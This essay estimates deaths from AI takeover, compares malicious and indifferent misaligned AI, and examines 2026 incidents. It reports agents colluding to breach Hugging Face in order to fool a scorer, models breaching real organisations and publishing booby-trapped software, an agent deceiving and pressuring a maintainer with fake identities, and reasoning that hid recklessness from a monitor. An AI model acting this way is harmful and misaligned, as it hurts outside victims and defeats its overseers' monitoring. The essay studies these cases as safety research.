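Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power. In it, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI intending to spread through space would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, and that delay would matter much more. Industry that grew as fast as possible might boil the oceans, so to keep people alive the AI would first have to put them in shelters or do more of its building elsewhere. Greenblatt guesses that this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

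Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts later will reach fewer of them. Greenblatt puts the loss from this delay at well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever use. Keeping people only as computer copies of their minds might use about a trillionth.

But a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of everything could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that cares a little about people might always find a better use for a galaxy.

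Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would save them can depend on whether its concern scales with its resources. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and saving humanity delays it long enough to lose one galaxy. If it sets aside a millionth of whatever it has for people, it can give up a thousand galaxies for them, so it saves them. If it instead values humanity as much as a fixed number of stars, say 1,000, it would leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, since that would use less than a billionth of one star's light. But it would not accept a delay that loses it 100 billion stars, so people would die before the gap could help them.

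Greenblatt replied that by caring he meant being willing to set aside a share. He thinks people care in this way, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this applied to humans but not to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The cow example can't settle the matter, because no one has ever had to choose between cows and a galaxy.

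Even an AI willing to set aside a share for people might fail to save them. It might be too impatient to build shelters, or fall too far behind rival AIs if it stopped to build them. It might also never do it, as large organisations neglect easy tasks that hardly matter to them. Another commenter suggested that an imitation requiring few resources could satisfy an AI's wish to have humans around, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet. Slight care would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover, when people are still a threat and the AI could lose far more than a month.

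Greenblatt estimates about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over. Industrial growth accounts for 15 points of that, killing during the takeover for about 5, and AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed for 4. He expects about half of all people to die, on average across possible outcomes. He got these figures by multiplying guesses, and he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. A commenter who followed the same reasoning put the chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive at 10 to 15 per cent, whereas Greenblatt had started from about 85 per cent.

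### Cruelty at the same discount

Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that a slightly malicious AI could do it as easily as a slightly caring one. If each of 1,000 motives has one chance in 1,000 of being cruel, the chance that at least one is cruel is again 63 per cent. In the example above, an AI that set aside a ten-billionth of its resources for cruelty would have ten billion stars to use. The output of one star like the sun could in theory power nearly four million billion billion human bodies at 100 watts each.

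An AI that wanted humans to suffer might not even delay its expansion to keep today's people alive. It could let everyone die and create new people from stored records once it had the resources of other stars. An AI that liked humans in general could also recreate them later, but this would do little for those who had died. To save the people alive today, an AI would have to act before its factories destroyed their habitat.

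A machine could also be both kind and cruel. In the formula G + w·H, slight kindness and even slighter cruelty add up to a small positive w, and nobody suffers. But if the machine sets aside separate resources for each motive, it may act on both. It could keep some people in comfort and torment others, or recreate people for each purpose.

Christiano deliberately left spite out of his argument, but his evidence from humans also supports the malice model. People protect endangered species, but they also take revenge, and some survey respondents say they would go to hell to make an enemy suffer. Emergent misalignment shows that language models can learn cruel as well as kind characters from text.

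There are still reasons to expect slight care more often than slight malice. Developers reward considerate behaviour and try to remove hostility when they find it. Writers also tend to present cruelty as wrong, so a model learns to avoid imitating cruel characters. These pressures are imperfect but mostly favour care. Competition between AI systems could favour malice if it rewarded systems that punished anyone who refused their demands.

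Greenblatt thinks an active wish to harm people is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its motives would probably end up caring about something less specific than the state of the people now alive. By the same reasoning, an AI might also drop a specific fondness for today's people and decide that it could make better creatures to be kind to.

Many slight motives would be neither kind nor cruel. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined AIs that wanted to make Earth beautiful, maximise obedience to the law or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. The commenter asked why an AI that acts on slight motives would act on the one people want rather than on these. Greenblatt replied that an AI could use few resources to keep people alive while doing something else with Earth. People would then survive but have little say in how they lived.

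### Kept for trade, study or ransom

An indifferent AI might keep people alive for what it could get from them. The usual reason for hope is the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so even the more productive country gains.

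But Freedonia gains only an hour from trade. If it could save five hours by taking Sylvania's farmland, it would gain more from conquest. Ricardo's law doesn't cover this case, because it compares trade only with leaving the other party alone. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Human work could likewise become worth less than the food people need.

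An AI might keep humans alive in exchange for something from another party. It could expect to meet aliens who care about humans, or it could engage in acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 75 per cent that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

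The second condition is a strong assumption. Buyers might prefer a zoo, or frozen specimens that have never changed. An AI that didn't yet know who the buyers were could store people as software and wait, to keep more options open. If no buyer ever came and nobody restarted the copies, those people would in effect be dead.

An AI's wish to study humans would protect them even less. A scientist needs only a sample to understand a species, so curiosity would give an AI no reason to keep eight billion people alive. It might scan a few thousand people and experiment on the copies.

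An AI that takes hostages has to keep them alive, but they are useful to it only if someone powerful cares about them. After a complete takeover, nobody on Earth would have anything left to offer, so the AI would have to threaten a rival AI or a distant civilisation. Greenblatt mentions that such threats could lead to outcomes worse than death. If the other side refused its demands and the AI carried out its threat, the hostages would suffer the fate the table gives for strong malice, even at w = 0.

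### Is extinction the worst outcome?

Nearly everyone agrees that killing eight billion people would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be a further evil. On one view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children. Other philosophers also count the loss of all that future people would have enjoyed and achieved. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent.

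The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years with a stable population, about 500 trillion more people would be born. That is more than 60,000 times the number alive today, and estimates that include settlements in space are far larger.

The philosopher David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks a world without people would be better than this one, though he opposes killing anyone to achieve it. If an AI persuaded everyone not to have children, Benatar could in principle approve of the outcome, while Derek Parfit would have considered it a catastrophe.

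How good the outcome would be if an AI cared slightly about humans depends on what one values. Suppose an AI lets everyone live a long and pleasant life in a reserve on Earth and takes the rest of the universe. Someone who counts only suffering and early death would consider this almost as good as humanity keeping control, but someone who also counts lost future generations might consider it nearly as bad as extinction, because almost all of them would be lost. Soares acknowledged that he cares more than most people do about what becomes of the wider universe, so the survival of a few billion people in a reserve matters less to his argument than it would to those people.

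How good the future would be may also depend on what replaces humanity. Some people would regard conscious machines that cared for one another as humanity's descendants. If such machines killed everyone, that would still be an atrocity, but a future full of them might be worth much more than one full of paperclips.

All three philosophical views rank permanent torment below quick extinction, because it adds suffering without giving people a future worth having. The ranking can change if the torment might end. On Sagan's figures, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the survivors escape and rebuild means an average of 500 billion future lives, so someone with Parfit's view might prefer a terrible captivity to extinction. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would probably still prefer extinction.

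People also disagree about where fates worse than death begin. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suspected that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would still object to it after thinking it over. He applies the same test when an AI rewires people's brains to make them approve of it.

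Because of that definition, his estimates can't be used to work out the probability of torment. His 8 per cent chance that an AI's active wish to harm people leads to many deaths includes painless killing and unwanted changes to people's minds, but leaves out some fates worse than death that don't count as death under his definition. The chance of torment could be higher or lower. Christiano gave no number, and said only that he didn't think misaligned AI was closely related to much worse outcomes. DiGiovanni judged the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, but also gave no number.

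The unknown probability of torment matters because torment could be much worse than death. If someone considers it 1,000 times as bad, a 0.01 per cent chance of it should worry them as much as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, while a 0.001 per cent chance should worry them only a tenth as much. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities of torment.

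## What early warning signs would tell the two apart, and what has been seen?

People have to judge how likely torment or extinction is from the way AI systems behave while they can still be switched off, because nobody can wait for either outcome to find out. The malice and indifference models predict different behavior during that time.

| Question | Malice (w below zero) | Indifference (w = 0) |
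|---|---|---|
| Does the harm serve a task? | Some of it serves none | Yes, or the system believes so |
| Does it continue when it sets the task back? | Yes, up to a point | No |
| Does it stop when the incentive goes? | No | Yes |
| Who suffers? | The same people or groups, even in unrelated tasks | Whoever is in the way |
| What does the system's reasoning dwell on? | The victim's suffering | The task |
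| Does it matter whether the victim is real? | Yes, it does more harm to a real one | No |

Comparing how a system treats real and simulated victims separates malice, indifference and care. A malicious system gains nothing from hurting a simulated person who feels nothing, so it would do more harm when the victim is real. A caring system would do less harm in that case, and an indifferent one would do about the same.

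A single warning sign is weak evidence of malice. Harm that serves no task may be a mistake, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a model can praise a torturer without giving up anything to hurt someone. A malicious system would keep causing the same kind of harm across many settings, even when it loses something by doing so.

### Why a clean record reassures so little

A malicious system that can plan ahead has good reason to behave well at first. Suppose it values each victim's suffering at one unit, and hurting a user today would forfeit a one in 1,000 chance of gaining power over a billion people. It would gain one unit and lose an expected million. An indifferent system faces the same choice with paperclips in place of victims, which is why Yudkowsky expected the paperclip maximizer to hide its aims until it was nearly certain of winning. A caring system behaves well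 anyway, so the three will look more alike as systems get better at planning.

A rough calculation shows how much concealment weakens a test. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 10 per cent chance of being malicious rather than indifferent or caring, and a test finds no hostility. If a malicious system wouldn't hide its hostility and the test would catch it 90 per cent of the time, the chance of malice drops to about 1 per cent. If it would hide so well that the test would catch it only 2 per cent of the time, the chance drops only to 9.8 per cent.

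Even the good test does nothing to rule out indifference. The probability of indifference rises from 60 to about 66 per cent because the test has made malice less likely. If most dangerous systems are indifferent, a developer who announces that a system shows no sign of hating people has answered the less important question.

An indifferent system (w = 0) can also hide its indifference. If it expects a penalty for harming people, it will leave them alone while it thinks someone is watching, and an observer may mistake this for concern. The most useful warnings will probably come from systems that can do harm but are too impatient, or too bad at planning, to hide it. Several such systems did harm in 2026.

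### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, which are language models set up to plan and act on their own. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers and private databases.

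Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked into why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
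|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents could already work out the secret codes without using the specified flaw, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for it. They hoped Hugging Face's private data would show them how to fool the scorer. The list of motives does not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users.

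They were wrong about the scorer, which did not read their records, so they could have earned full marks by handing in the codes they had. The attack gained them nothing, and an observer who judged only by results might have called it pointless destruction. The first sign in the table therefore has to be about what a system believes will help.

It also has to be about the goal the system pursues, which may not be the one in its instructions. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, but they pursued a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

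Some of the agents held back even though they gained nothing by it. One could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it carried on with the rest of the attack. An agent that wanted to hurt the company would have welcomed the chance to delete its machines. Another agent vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher to ask for access to data. A third recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it.

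The agent that coordinated much of the cheating also seemed to lose interest in the attack when it stopped looking useful. It had hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the practice programs, but other agents found no connection. This is what the indifference model predicts, but the evidence is unclear because many agents, including the attack's leaders, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably for some outside reason.

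The agents showed little sign of concern for the victims. Around the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but the answer rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

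The agents treated one another differently. Some ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though running them would probably make them fail their own tasks. This suggests that they gave other agents a positive weight. They may not have given up much, since several believed they had already spoiled their chances. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Even so, the picture of a machine that cares only about its own task does not fit these agents well. Hundreds of agents that help one another and disregard people could do more damage than the same number working alone.

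This account of the attackers' motives has several limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, most of them very long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make motives look better than they were. They had no time to check the labels in the table carefully, and they could not run the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent of the attackers. Their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

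Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models had no malicious intent, as one would expect the company to say. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, had less reason to be charitable but reached a similar view. Fortune quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, rather cautiously.

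### When the target turns out to be real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic saw "no evidence" that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and blamed the harm mainly on the models' false belief that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

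In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. This time it edited the evidence the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the records. These reruns are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on motive to come out of these incidents.

Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although it made the model more likely to mention possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

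Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 10 to a model, that it counts the harm to a real organisation as 12, and that it puts the chance that the target is real at q. Going ahead is then worth

10 − 12q

which stays above zero until q passes about 83 per cent. A model with a weak concern for people would therefore carry on through a good deal of doubt and stop when it was sure. An indifferent model would carry on even when it was sure, and a malicious one would become keener. Mythos 5's behaviour fits weak concern best, or perhaps a rule against attacking real systems that the model was reluctant to apply. There is a less comforting possibility too, which is that overwhelming evidence of a real target also made it expect to get caught.

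The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks more like carelessness about permission than a wish to do damage. An unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic at first found this encouraging, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

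Anthropic also built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to someone they believed was real.

The absence of hostile reasoning is even weaker evidence against malice than it seems. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An automated monitor that checked models' written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the booby-trapped software, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. If a model's reasoning can hide recklessness from a monitor without any apparent intent, a malicious model trying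 to hide its aims could presumably do so more effectively.

### Pressure on a maintainer

Both of those cases involved attacks on companies' computers, but UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that targeted a person. The institute had run cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

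In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

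The maintainer might well have felt personally targeted. UK AISI's explanation is that the agent wanted to solve the exercise and that deception was a by-product. The agent's choice of target supports this, because the maintainer was the person who could approve the code. An agent with a grudge would have had reason to pester the maintainer even after finding another way to solve the exercise.

Some agents misbehaved after a mistake in their instructions led them to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. This does not point to malice, since a system with w = 0 takes whichever route looks most promising and has no reason to prefer a harmless one. But developers can't prevent such behaviour just by making sure that every task has a permitted solution. UK AISI could not establish when the agent understood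 that it was dealing with real people, so the incident is poor evidence about how the agent weighed their interests.

An earlier incident looks more like spite. An autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic interprets this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision, which would make it instrumental hostility. But people also write such posts to get even after losing an argument, and language models are trained on many of them.

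The post alone can't show which it was. It would help to know whether the agent would have withdrawn the attack if the maintainer had accepted the code, and whether it would have continued attacking him once the decision was final. We would also need to know what the agent's owner had told it to do.

### What the searches could find

These incidents are a biased sample, because the agents in the July attacks all had tasks in which breaking into something was the way to succeed. A malicious agent and an indifferent one would both have broken in, so the break-ins are almost no evidence of which kind of agent was responsible. Malice can be judged only from what the agents did beyond their tasks or refrained from doing. The agent that left Hugging Face's machines running is therefore more informative than the hundreds that attacked them.

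The way people looked for incidents adds to the bias. After missing a fourth break-in, from January, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that gave someone cruel advice in an ordinary conversation. UK AISI found its incident because a security alarm detected unusual data leaving its systems, and cruelty would not necessarily set off such an alarm.

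According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Finding more such incidents makes the danger from task-driven agents more certain, but it can't show that malicious agents are rare, because the count leaves out whatever a system managed to hide.

Most of the evidence about motive also comes from the companies that built the models, or depends on their cooperation. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Conditions improved in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's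 internal tools and publish findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

METR has since published a study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from METR's investigation of the break-ins. METR's findings on the break-ins could change our understanding of what drove Mythos 5, as Anthropic's own second look did.

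### Offering harm that gains nothing

An experiment could distinguish malice from indifference if it gave a system the chance to do harm that would not help its other goals, or would set them back. More incidents like those already seen would not settle the question, however well people investigated them.

Suppose a system earns points for sorting documents. On the same computer, it can delete either a stranger's only copies of some family photographs or the same number of blank images. Researchers vary how deleting each set affects the score.

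| Effect of deleting either set | Indifferent system | Malicious system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 points | Deletes both | Deletes both | Deletes either at random |
| No effect | Has no preference | Deletes the photographs | Deletes either at random |
| Loses 2 points | Deletes neither | Deletes the photographs if its malice is strong enough | Deletes either at random |

An indifferent system and a malicious one behave the same way when deletion earns points, as in the incidents of July 2026. Their behavior differs only when deletion stops earning points. The test includes blank images because models make mistakes. If a system deletes photographs and blank images equally often at a loss, it is probably confused. Only deleting more photographs than blank images suggests malice. Raising the penalty then measures how strong the malice is. If a system still deletes the photographs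 at a loss of 4 points but not at a loss of 6, it values the owner's distress at between 4 and 6 points.

Researchers could test whether a system targets a particular person by putting that person's files into many unrelated tasks. To test for a grudge, they could have the person reject the system's work, as the matplotlib maintainer did, and then remove any power the person had over the system. An indifferent system would then stop targeting the person.

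Rare malice would take many trials to find. If a system chose to do harm that left it worse off once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and researchers would need around 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. People have far more conversations than that with a popular model each day.

Records of real incidents would be good starting points for tests. Researchers could take the record up to the moment when an agent controlled somebody's servers, edit it so that the agent already had everything its task required, and see whether the agent then logged off or started deleting things. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the attack on Hugging Face because they had no access to the main model. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data.

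The system also has to believe that the photographs belong to someone. A malicious system gains nothing from deleting files it thinks researchers made up, and any system that suspects a test has reason to leave them alone, whatever its goals. Researchers can suppress some of a model's internal signs of recognising a test, as they did in the blackmail experiments, but they can't be sure they have suppressed them all. They would therefore learn far more from a model that kept deleting the photographs at a loss to itself than from one that left them alone.
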